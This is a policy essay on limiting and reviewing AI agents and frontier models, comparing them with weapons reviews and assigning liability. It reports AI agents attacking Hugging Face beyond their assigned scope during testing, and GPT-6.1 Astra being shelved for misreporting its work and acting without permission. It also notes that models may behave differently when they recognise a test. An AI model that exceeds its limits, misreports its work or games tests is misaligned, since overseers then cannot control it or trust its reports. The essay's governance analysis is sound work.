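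These cases don't show how often ordinary agents fail. The worst of them involved models that testers had asked to hack, and a purchasing agent has much less reason to leave the ordering system. But few shops can build barriers as well as a leading AI company.

In the three cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers had relied on both barriers around the agents and what the agents were told. The advice to enforce limits outside the agent is still right, because the institute's results show how often a capable model may exceed a limit stated only in its task. But somebody has to check the barrier before each use, for example by confirming from inside it that forbidden addresses can't be reached, and then watch for traffic that shouldn't exist.

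An agent's permissions should also lapse unless someone renews them, because a stop button works only if someone knows when to press it. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a version of this for military agents, in which an agent that misses a scheduled check-in with its operator may take only reversible actions until contact resumes. Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions.

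### Harm inside the limits

Even a limit that holds perfectly permits any action within it. The purchasing agent could use its 20 orders to buy parts that don't fit, or send a supplier an insulting email. Caps work best on things people can count, but some serious harms take only one action. An agent allowed to read a single personnel file could reveal an employee's illness in one email.

Small actions can also add up. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget" to deal with this. Each action *a* gets a score *s*(*a*) between 0 and 1 for how hard it is to undo, and the agent must pause and ask a person for permission once

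*s*(*a*₁) + *s*(*a*₂) + … + *s*(*a*ₙ) ≥ *B*

where *B* is a budget set by the commander. If sending an email to a supplier scores 0.1 and the budget is 5, the agent has to ask after 50 emails. The agent must also present its planned actions in advance, with an estimate of how much of the budget they will use.

Adding the scores catches a long series of small steps, but it can miss steps that are dangerous only in combination. Deleting a backup might score 0.1 because the original still exists, and deleting the original might score 0.1 because there is a backup. Together, the two deletions use only 0.2 of the budget but destroy the data. The score for each action therefore has to depend on what the agent has already done, which is much harder to calculate. Sahoo demonstrates the budget only in an invented surveillance mission, so there is no evidence yet of how well it would work with real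 agents.

Limits on individual agents also do little to restrict what a group of them can do. If the shop runs ten purchasing agents with the same caps, the worst loss for each period rises from €10,000 to €100,000. A more likely problem is that all ten notice the same shortage of boxes and each orders a month's supply. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have a budget of 5 each, but the group has a budget of 25 instead of 40, so all eight must stop once they have used a little over 3 each on average. A collective cap has to be applied at a point that all the agents' actions pass through, such as the shop's bank account. Such a cap would not have helped against the agents in the Hugging Face attack if they were communicating through channels whose use nobody was counting.

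Tight limits also interrupt legitimate work. If 2% of the shop's legitimate orders exceed €500, the agent will have to ask for help about once every four working days. That is a small nuisance for a shop, but an interruption can do much more harm if an agent needs access to an unfamiliar system to repair an urgent fault. General-purpose agents are attractive largely because they can handle tasks that nobody planned for, and tight limits remove part of that advantage.

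The manager therefore has a reason every week to relax the limits. She sees the orders that the cap blocks but not the losses it prevents. If she raises the cap per order by a quarter every three months, no single increase will look reckless, but after two years the cap will be almost €3,000 and the worst loss in one period will have grown from €10,000 to about €60,000. The Pentagon's directive addresses this problem by requiring a weapon to go back for senior approval if changes take it outside what officials approved. The shop could use a simpler rule, under which every increase expires after a week unless someone other than the manager approves making it permanent.

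### Does the law require such limits?

No AI law in force or pending in the EU generally requires a deployer to limit how long an agent runs, what it can reach or how much it can do. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, will require providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and limits are an obvious way to do that. Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard for the Act's cybersecurity requirements would have to cover where and how a tool-using agent's privileges are enforced. But a provider could try to meet these duties in other ways, and the purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk. The frontier AI laws in California and New York are mainly about published safety plans and incident reports.

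The AI Act sets limits very close to the Geneva limits on police use of real-time face recognition in public places. Police may use it only for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person, and normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. The authorisation must limit the use to the time, area and people strictly necessary. Legislators evidently accepted a search for one missing child at one station, but not a permanent search for everybody everywhere. The Act also limits real-world tests of many high-risk systems to six months, which can be extended once by another six months.

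Financial law goes further. Since 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to cap the value and volume of orders and the number of messages their systems send, and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Since 2011, the United States has required brokers with direct market access to set financial limits in advance. That rule was in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, but it did not prevent the firm's losses because Knight had not put proper limits in place. The regulator found this out only after the losses and later fined the firm $12 million for inadequate controls.

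A comparable duty for agents could require deployers to set a limit of each kind and enforce it outside the model. The law need not fix the numbers, since €500 may be too much for a shop and far too little for a hospital. But letting deployers choose them would leave the same gap as the Geneva text, in which almost any number counts as a limit. Deployers should therefore have to calculate the worst loss their limits allow, test that the limits hold, and record every increase and who approved it.

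## Are legal reviews of new weapons a model for reviewing frontier AI before release?

A company may set an agent's limits badly, so somebody else should check them before the agent starts work. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, creates a similar duty for weapons. It obliges each party to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Governments that want to vet frontier AI before release could borrow from this procedure, although most of its results are secret.

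### How lawyers review a weapon

The ICRC (2016) explains that the duty to review a weapon begins when a state first studies it and continues through prototypes to purchase. An air force that wants to buy a weapon like the Harpy must do its own review even if another country has already approved the weapon. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan 2026) adds that the air force can't rely on the manufacturer's legal opinion either.

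Reviewers first ask whether Article 36 covers the purchase, which it does for any new weapon, means or method of warfare. They then look for a specific ban, such as the treaties against chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If they find none, they apply the general rules, under which a weapon is unlawful if it is designed to cause injury beyond any military need or is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody could aim it at a military target. The Harpy passes both tests because it attacks radars, and in at least some places a crew can aim it at military ones.

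Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. A rifle is lawful even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it. Most weapons therefore pass, and the most useful result of a review is often the restrictions it places on a weapon's use. A sensible restriction for the Harpy would allow launches only where the crew has a recent list of civilian transmitters. Buchan gives the example of an armed robotic vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse in rough conditions. The reviewer can pass those results on to commanders so that they know when not to use the vehicle.

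*SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes how nine countries organise legal reviews of new weapons. The evidence usually includes a technical description, test results and medical opinions on the wounds a weapon causes. Germany also requires a statement of the weapon's reliability. The Netherlands usually leaves reliability to the officials who buy the weapon. That makes sense for a rifle, but less so for an autonomous weapon, because its reliability helps determine whom it hits.

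The Dutch commission can approve a weapon, approve it with conditions or reject it, and it has approved very few without conditions. New Zealand's armed forces may not develop or buy a weapon that fails its review. Belgium's commission only gives advice, though its superiors usually follow that advice.

A weapon needs another review if it changes significantly. In Buchan's view, making a drone lighter to save fuel isn't a significant change, but modifying network-defense software so that it can attack an intruder's network is. He also argues that programs such as Lavender need a review because they help choose targets, even if people make the final decision. On that reading, an army that adopted a frontier model to suggest targets would have to review the model. The United States limits its reviews to weapons and weapon systems, so it might not review such a model.

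### The Pentagon's additional review

The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but it has required legal reviews of its weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review for autonomous weapons. The Phalanx is exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering the first time and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment the second. The Department of Defense sets out what they must verify each time.

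| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The controls, training and doctrine have worked in demonstrations |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | The tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour |
| Failures | The design reduces their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in the surroundings, the data and the use |
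| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The officials approve plans first and results later, when they can still reject a weapon whose plans looked sound. But by then the department has spent years and a lot of money on it, which makes refusing harder.

Any of the four officials who review a weapon can ask the deputy secretary to waive their review because of urgent military need. A separate legal review is still required.

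### What the reviews have achieved

Few states are known to review their weapons. In 2006 the ICRC knew of nine. In 2016, when 174 states had ratified the protocol, it put the number at between 15 and 20. Buchan still gives fewer than 20, but he takes that figure from a 2019 article, The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. The true number may be higher, because a state can review weapons without telling anyone.

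Even the states that describe their procedures rarely disclose the results. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the United States classifies its reviews, and the Netherlands shows them only to government employees who need them. Sweden is more open and lets anyone ask to see unclassified documents. An independent delegation of Swedish lawyers, doctors, engineers and military experts completes two or three reviews a year, but it can only advise, and the agency that wants the weapon can appeal to the government.

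It is hard to find a weapon that a review has stopped. The British organisation Article 36 (2016) pointed out that reviews had no international oversight and that there was no evidence they had prevented problematic weapons. One reason may be that some weapons are dropped before they are formally refused, so they never appear in the records as refusals. The Dutch commission warns the armed forces early when a refusal is likely, so that they can withdraw the request or propose another weapon.

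There is better evidence that reviews change how armed forces use weapons. Belgium's commission used tests on dummies and computer models to recommend safe distances for non-lethal projectiles, and the Dutch commission extensively revised one of its opinions in 2015. These results are modest, but they can be expected from legal reviews because reviewers mostly assess the circumstances in which a weapon is lawful.

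Weapons that learn are particularly hard to review because reviewers can approve only the version they have tested, and a weapon that learns in the field may behave differently a month later. Its makers may also be unable to explain why it did well in the tests. Buchan says reviewers who can't get satisfactory answers should impose strict conditions, such as limiting the weapon to defence, to predictable surroundings or to use under direct human control. If those conditions are inadequate, reviewers may have to reject the weapon.

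Views differ on when a weapon should be reviewed again after approval. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their time in service, while Buchan thinks a new review is necessary only after a material change. In its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS took a position similar to Buchan's and asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and engages targets.

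Changes too small to count as "material" can add up. Suppose the software firm updates the bank's recruiting agent every week, and each update changes the result for a random 1% of applications. No single update looks significant, but after a year about 41% of applications would have been affected at least once (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 0.41). Reviewers should therefore compare each version with the one they last approved, not just with last week's. The American directive makes this comparison, since the test is whether a modified weapon still falls within its earlier approval.

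### What exists for frontier AI

Laws in the EU, California and New York require developers to assess their own frontier models and disclose some of what they find. No law in these jurisdictions requires a public authority to approve a model before its release.

The AI Act has imposed duties on providers of models with systemic risk since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

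The voluntary code of practice makes the assessment more specific. Before release, a company that has signed it must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Usually, it must also have independent evaluators test the model. The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree, but the Commission can later require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Companies can comply with the Act without signing the code, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

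California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but it can't forbid a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous.

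Another California bill, SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that state-approved private organisations certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits in return. These outside reviewers might still depend on developers for income, so the state would have to watch for certifiers that attract customers by being lenient.

New York came closer to setting a standard that a model could fail. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much closer to California's. Illinois has taken up frontier AI separately in SB 315, so developers may face somewhat different requirements in each state.

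Government testing is also mostly voluntary. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models by agreement with developers, and neither can block a release. The UK institute had a version of GPT-6 Astra before it came out, but did not publish the finding about attacks outside the model's assigned scope until 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model. The institute could warn OpenAI privately, but customers could not take the result into account until it was published.

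On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press reported that it was voluntary. It could still be useful if the auditors examine the models, because an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its procedures might approve a company whose procedures call for the wrong tests.

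Developers' frameworks come closest to being rules for deciding whether a model may be released. OpenAI's framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. On 1 September 2026, the company placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest level for hacking, "Critical". Two days later it began a release that withheld the full hacking abilities from most users, which in a weapons review would be approval with conditions.

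### The release that OpenAI stopped

A few weeks later, OpenAI's review led it to decide against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

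The model was better than earlier ones at finishing demanding tasks without help, and less likely to give up when it met an obstacle. But it didn't always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from being lazy. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting on its work, as quoted in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

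OpenAI's decision is stronger public evidence of a refusal than anything in the record of weapons reviews. The company abandoned a nearly finished product the day before its annual developer conference and said why. It gave no new release date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weaker evidence that companies can be left to review themselves. OpenAI chose the tests, decided what counted as passing and judged the result. Press accounts don't say how far the model fell short, so outsiders can't tell whether it failed badly or would have passed had the company been under less public pressure. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another failure would have been unusually damaging. A developer with less to lose from bad publicity, or closer to running out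 of money, might have released the same model.

A company can also change its own rules, whereas an army that wants a particular weapon can't rewrite the law of armed conflict to get it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company does little if its competitors continue.

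Shelving a release also leaves the model inside the company. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a review just before release would have come too late to prevent the attack. Article 36 requires the review to start while a weapon is still under study, and the American directive requires approval before formal development.

### What is worth copying

| | Article 36 review | Pentagon's senior review | EU rules and code of practice | Developer's framework under SB 53 |
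|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Would its use break international law in some or all circumstances? | Does it allow appropriate human judgment, limit failures and comply with the law? | Are the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria the provider sets out? | Do the catastrophic risks stay within the developer's own thresholds? |
| Reviewer's independence | Usually the armed forces or their ministry, with a separate body in Sweden | Senior officials of the same department | The provider, usually with outside evaluators, reporting to the AI Office | The developer, which must disclose the role of any outside evaluators |
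| Stage | From first study to adoption | Before development and before fielding | Before release and afterwards | By release, with separate reports on internal use |
| Power to refuse | Binding in some states, advisory in others | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict a model later | Only the developer's own |
| Publication | Rare | None, apart from reports to Congress | Summaries where necessary | The framework and a summary of the assessment |
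| Review after a change | After a significant change | When a change goes beyond the approval | When the reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, and usually every six months for the most capable models | For a substantially modified model |

The buyer's duty to review a weapon is the easiest part to apply to AI. An air force must do its own review of the Harpy, while the AI Act places most of the work on the seller. In most cases the software firm will assess its own recruiting agent, and the bank can largely rely on that assessment. The Act will require some deployers, including banks that score borrowers, to assess the effect on people's rights before first use, but it will not require this of a private bank that buys a hiring tool.

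The bank can't examine the model as closely as its developer can, and a full review by every customer would waste a lot of work. But the bank knows which jobs it is filling and who applies. It could run 200 old applications through the agent, changing the names on some, and compare the results with experienced recruiters' decisions. This would take a few days, and the bank could refuse to buy the agent if it did badly.

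The second feature to copy is that every state reviewing a weapon under Article 36 starts from the same question, which the manufacturer didn't write. The phrase "in some or all circumstances" is especially useful because answering the question then involves saying where a weapon is acceptable as well as whether it is. A comparable question for frontier AI would be whether the model, with the safeguards that will actually be in place, would create an unacceptable risk of serious harm in some or all of the ways people will use it.

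Weapons reviewers can judge a new weapon against more than a century of treaties. For AI, legislators would have to decide how much risk is unacceptable, and New York's first attempt shows that this is politically difficult. Even a vague legal test would help, though, because a regulator could then ask a company to defend its thresholds instead of only checking that it had followed them.

Review after a change needs some adjustment for AI agents, because a model can become more dangerous without anyone altering it, for example if a company gives it a payment card or access to the live website. Buchan's software that starts to attack intruders' networks is a similar case, since the concern is what the system can now do. The law should therefore require another review when a model gains important new tools or permissions, as well as after further training.

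Frontier AI reviews should not copy the secret self-review used for weapons. Some secrecy about weapons is unavoidable, because an enemy could use a list of a missile's weaknesses. An AI developer has similar reasons to withhold a working method of attack or instructions for making a toxin. But it can publish who reviewed the model, what they tested, which conditions they set and whether they agreed, since these details would not help an attacker much.

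Giving an independent reviewer the power to refuse a release is a harder choice, because governments can abuse that power. A federal court has found that the Pentagon unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, and an official who could block releases would have a more direct way to punish a company. A government might also press a reviewer to approve a model it wanted for its own use. Sweden's system is a reasonable starting point because it has a standing body outside the ministry and a right of appeal, but for AI the appeal should go to a court and the decisions should be binding.

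Such a body would have to work much faster than Sweden's. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 about a month after GPT-6, and a reviewer that handles two or three cases a year couldn't keep up with even one company. The body would need access to models during training, and it could concentrate on what had changed since the last approved version. It would also need more technical staff than most weapons reviews have. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says that testing weapons with autonomous features already takes considerable money and expertise.

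### A model has no normal use

A weapons review depends on knowing the weapon's normal use. Reviewers know that crews will fire the Harpy at radars, so they can test it against them. A general-purpose model might sort job applications, repair a website and help a student with chemistry. Its developer can't list all its uses, because customers will invent new ones after release.

The usual legal questions are also less useful for AI models. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Germany will introduce a weapon only if there are enough realistic situations in which its forces could use it lawfully. Almost any AI model would pass this test, since most people use AI models for harmless things. Weapons reviews can defensibly leave out misuse because trained soldiers use the weapons under orders. An AI model may have 100 million untrained and unvetted users. If one in 100,000 wants to commit a serious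 crime with it, that is 1,000 people, so misuse is part of the model's expected use.

One solution is to review what a model can do, whatever its developer intends. OpenAI's levels for hacking capability work this way, and the Geneva definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on capability. Reviewers then don't have to predict each use. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, for example, they don't need to know which users want to make one.

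But it is difficult to prove that a model can't do something. A tester may give up before finding the right instructions, and a model may recognise the test and behave differently. Dangerous capabilities are also often useful. The skill that lets a model break into a network, for example, helps the network's owner find the weak points first. And capability tests wouldn't have caught the problem with GPT-6.1, which OpenAI shelved because of how it behaved, even though its ability to finish tasks had improved.

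Another solution is to review each deployment. The bank's recruiting agent has a normal use, even though the model inside it doesn't, so reviewers can test the agent on job applications. The AI Act's high-risk rules work roughly this way. Reviewers can also set conditions suited to that use, such as holding rejection letters for a day.

Reviewing each deployment works poorly for dangers that are the same everywhere. If a model tends to lie about what it has done, a thousand customers would each have to discover the problem, and most of them couldn't fix it. Deployment reviews also miss criminals who sign up for ordinary accounts, since nobody reviews what they plan to do with the model. The underlying model therefore also needs its own review.

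A third approach is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Britain made such cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is safe, and the regulator checks the argument for flaws.

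The shop from the previous section could write a short one for its purchasing agent. The main claim would be that the agent can't lose more than €10,000 in an eight-hour period. That follows from three smaller claims: no order can exceed €500, the agent can't place more than 20 orders in that time, and it has no other way to spend money. The bank's refusal of a €501 payment is evidence for the first, and the ordering system's refusal of a 21st order is evidence for the second. A reviewer would probably spend most of her time on the third, because she has to look for every other account, contract and password the agent could use.

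*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument that a frontier model is safe. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm. The first argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so developers will increasingly need the other two. The third is the hardest to support, because good behaviour in tests may not continue in use.

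Safety cases deal fairly well with general-purpose AI's lack of a defined normal use, because the developer has to specify one. For example, the developer might claim that a model is safe as a coding assistant without access to live systems. The reviewer tests that claim, and the developer must make a new case before giving the model that access. The developer must also show that customers can't easily go beyond the approved uses, so the review also covers misuse.

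Like any other procedure, a safety case can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who wrote and checked it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

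A developer that has already announced a release date has at least as much incentive to assume its model is safe. The reviewer should therefore be independent and try to prove the developer's safety case wrong, with enough access to run tests the developer didn't choose. It would make sense to use capability tests to decide which models need a full safety case, and to have buyers do a shorter check of ordinary deployments.

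None of this works as well for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can run a copy, remove its safeguards and give it new tools, and the developer can't recall it. A reviewer can't limit approval of such a model to coding, just as an army couldn't sell a weapon to the public and ensure that buyers fired it only at radars. The safety case for an open release has to hold for almost anything people might do with the model, and fewer of the most capable models will meet that standard.

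## Who answers when responsibility is spread over many parties?

Reviewers will sometimes approve a system that later hurts somebody. One company may have trained the model, another built an agent on it, a customer deployed the agent and an employee approved what it did. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called the difficulty of assigning responsibility among so many contributors the "problem of many hands". Some philosophers see a worse possibility with machines that learn, which is that nobody is at fault.

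### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about learning machines, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Combined, the argument runs as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. A machine that learns, or chooses its own targets, can act in ways that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
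3. The machine can't be responsible either, because nothing would count as punishing it.
4. Such machines will therefore do some harm for which it is fair to hold nobody responsible.

Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons. He compared these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for a commander to control fully but can't bear the full blame themselves.

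One reply is that the first premise is too strict, because a commander who knowingly takes a risk is responsible if things go wrong. The owner of a dog that has bitten people is responsible for the next bite, even if she couldn't have predicted when it would happen. Similarly, a commander who launches a Harpy knowing that it may mistake one kind of radar for another is responsible if it does. Sparrow thought this reply fair for artillery, but less and less fair as weapons become more autonomous. The commander's responsibility also depends largely on what she knew. If she knew only the weapon's overall error rate, she didn't in any real sense accept the risk that all its errors would hit ambulances.

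Another reply is that the state is responsible whether or not any individual was at fault. That gives the victims' families someone to claim against, which may be what they need most. But Sparrow's argument was about blame, and state responsibility doesn't establish whether anyone did wrong.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap exists depends on people's decisions about who must answer for a technology, not on the technology itself. Much of the evidence supports her. When the Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the computer's criteria were too broad and the battery lacked the codes for a second identity check. Somebody could have been made responsible for preventing each of these failures. In the remaining cases, everyone did their job well and the machine still did something nobody could have expected. This can happen in ordinary accidents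 too. It will probably happen more often with general-purpose agents, which meet more untested situations, but the law shouldn't start from these cases when so many failures have a more ordinary explanation.

### How armed forces assign responsibility

The December 2025 draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems repeats the 2019 principle that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and adds that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible across the weapon's whole life cycle. The draft relies partly on the chain of command to hold individuals accountable, and Stop Killer Robots wanted it understood that this chain must always consist of humans.

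In a chain of command, every soldier has a superior who can give orders, and every superior has to supervise the people below. International criminal law turns this into a form of liability called command responsibility. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I and the case law of the international tribunals, a prosecutor has to prove that a subordinate committed a crime and that the commander:

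- had effective control over the subordinate, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish the crime, whatever their ranks;
- knew of the crime or had reason to know;
- failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it or punish it.

Commanders can't escape responsibility by choosing not to find out what their forces are doing. An officer who receives reports that her crews are firing at ambulances has reason to know about it, even if she leaves the reports unread.

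The doctrine fits people better than machines, because a weapon isn't a subordinate and can't commit a crime without intentions. If a Harpy destroys a civilian transmitter and its crew committed no crime, the prosecutor has to charge the commander with a crime of her own. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires that she meant to cause the harm or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, but recklessness also requires proof of her state of mind. A commander who believed her weapon was right 98 times in 100 has a good defence under either test.

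Courts have struggled to decide when commanders are responsible even when the weapons were ordinary. In 2011 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because its judges treated shells landing more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges found no basis for the 200-metre threshold and acquitted him by three votes to two. An autonomous weapon would raise the same question of how much error proves a crime. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, also by three to two. He was the first person the court had convicted as a commander. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from another country.

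Most cases never reach a court. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew believed they were firing at a different building. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, on the grounds that nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

AI adds to the difficulty because the commander may know little about where a recommendation came from. An opinion piece on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike on a target recommended by an ally's system. The commander didn't build the system and can't fully audit it. According to the article, published Australian doctrine doesn't yet specify what standard applies to that decision. A prosecutor would find it hard to prove what such a commander had reason to know.

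State responsibility faces fewer obstacles of this kind. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. But victims usually can't sue a foreign state over a military operation, so they depend on their own government to take up the case. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, the United States took almost eight years to agree to pay the Iranian victims' families $61.8 million. It did not admit liability, and nobody on the crew faced trial.

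### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over the system. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's use, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

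The best-known example since then is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her earlier path, so it couldn't predict where she was going. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving, and months earlier it had cut the staff in each test car from two to one.

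The NTSB concluded that Rafaela Vasquez, the one person left, had been looking at her phone and that this was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Uber's weak supervision of drivers, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing causes. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' probation.

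She only partly fits Elish's idea, because she did have some control. The NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least brake. But Uber had designed a job that consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours, and it rarely checked the camera recordings that showed whether drivers were paying attention. The safety investigators could divide the causes among several parties, but prosecutors needed a defendant whose own conduct met the definition of a crime, and the person in the driving seat was by far the easiest fit.

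### One injury, four parties

European law offers a victim more than this, but which law applies depends on the kind of harm. The law covers injuries better than lost jobs, so a hospital is a better test than the bank's recruiting agent. Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with chest pain. An AI agent reads her notes and ranks her as non-urgent because it underestimates women's risk of heart attack. A nurse with 30 other patients clicks approve. The woman waits four hours and suffers permanent heart damage. A software firm built the agent on another company's general-purpose model and sold it to the hospital. Emergency triage is on the AI Act's high-risk list, and this example assumes that the Act's postponed duties have taken effect.

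**The model developer** must give the software firm documentation of what its model can and can't do. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce that risk. It owes no specific duty to emergency patients, but it could still have to compensate the woman under the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes companies liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The woman would have to show that the model itself was defective, not merely a bad choice for triage, which is hard when the model has no defined normal use.

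**The software firm** is the provider of the high-risk system. It has to manage the risks, test the agent and make human oversight possible, and it is the obvious company for her to sue as manufacturer. A court can order it to disclose evidence if her claim is plausible. If the firm refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective, unless the firm rebuts this. The same presumption applies if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help her win compensation as well as expose the firm to a fine. The firm also can't reduce what it owes her by pointing to the nurse, because the directive rules out reductions for a third party's act or omission, which is the closest European law comes to a rule against moral crumple zones.

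**The hospital**, as the deployer, has to follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers, monitor the agent and stop using it if it presents a serious risk. The woman can sue the hospital for medical negligence under national law, which generally also makes employers pay for their employees' mistakes at work.

The hospital could have become a provider itself. Under Article 25, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, points out that this can happen by accident when staff use a general-purpose tool for a high-risk task or build their own agent to do it. A doctor who set up an AI office assistant to sort emergency patients could make the hospital a provider without management knowing. The blog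 recommends using technical controls as well as a policy to prevent this.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still cooperate with the new provider and supply information and technical access. It need not supply these if it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 thus prevents every party from claiming to be a mere user, but it can also put the heaviest duties on an organisation that has no engineers to carry them out.

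**The nurse** has no duties of her own under the AI Act, and in practice the hospital would usually pay any damages. She could still lose her job or licence, or be prosecuted if a court might find her conduct grossly negligent. Product liability does not protect her from these consequences.

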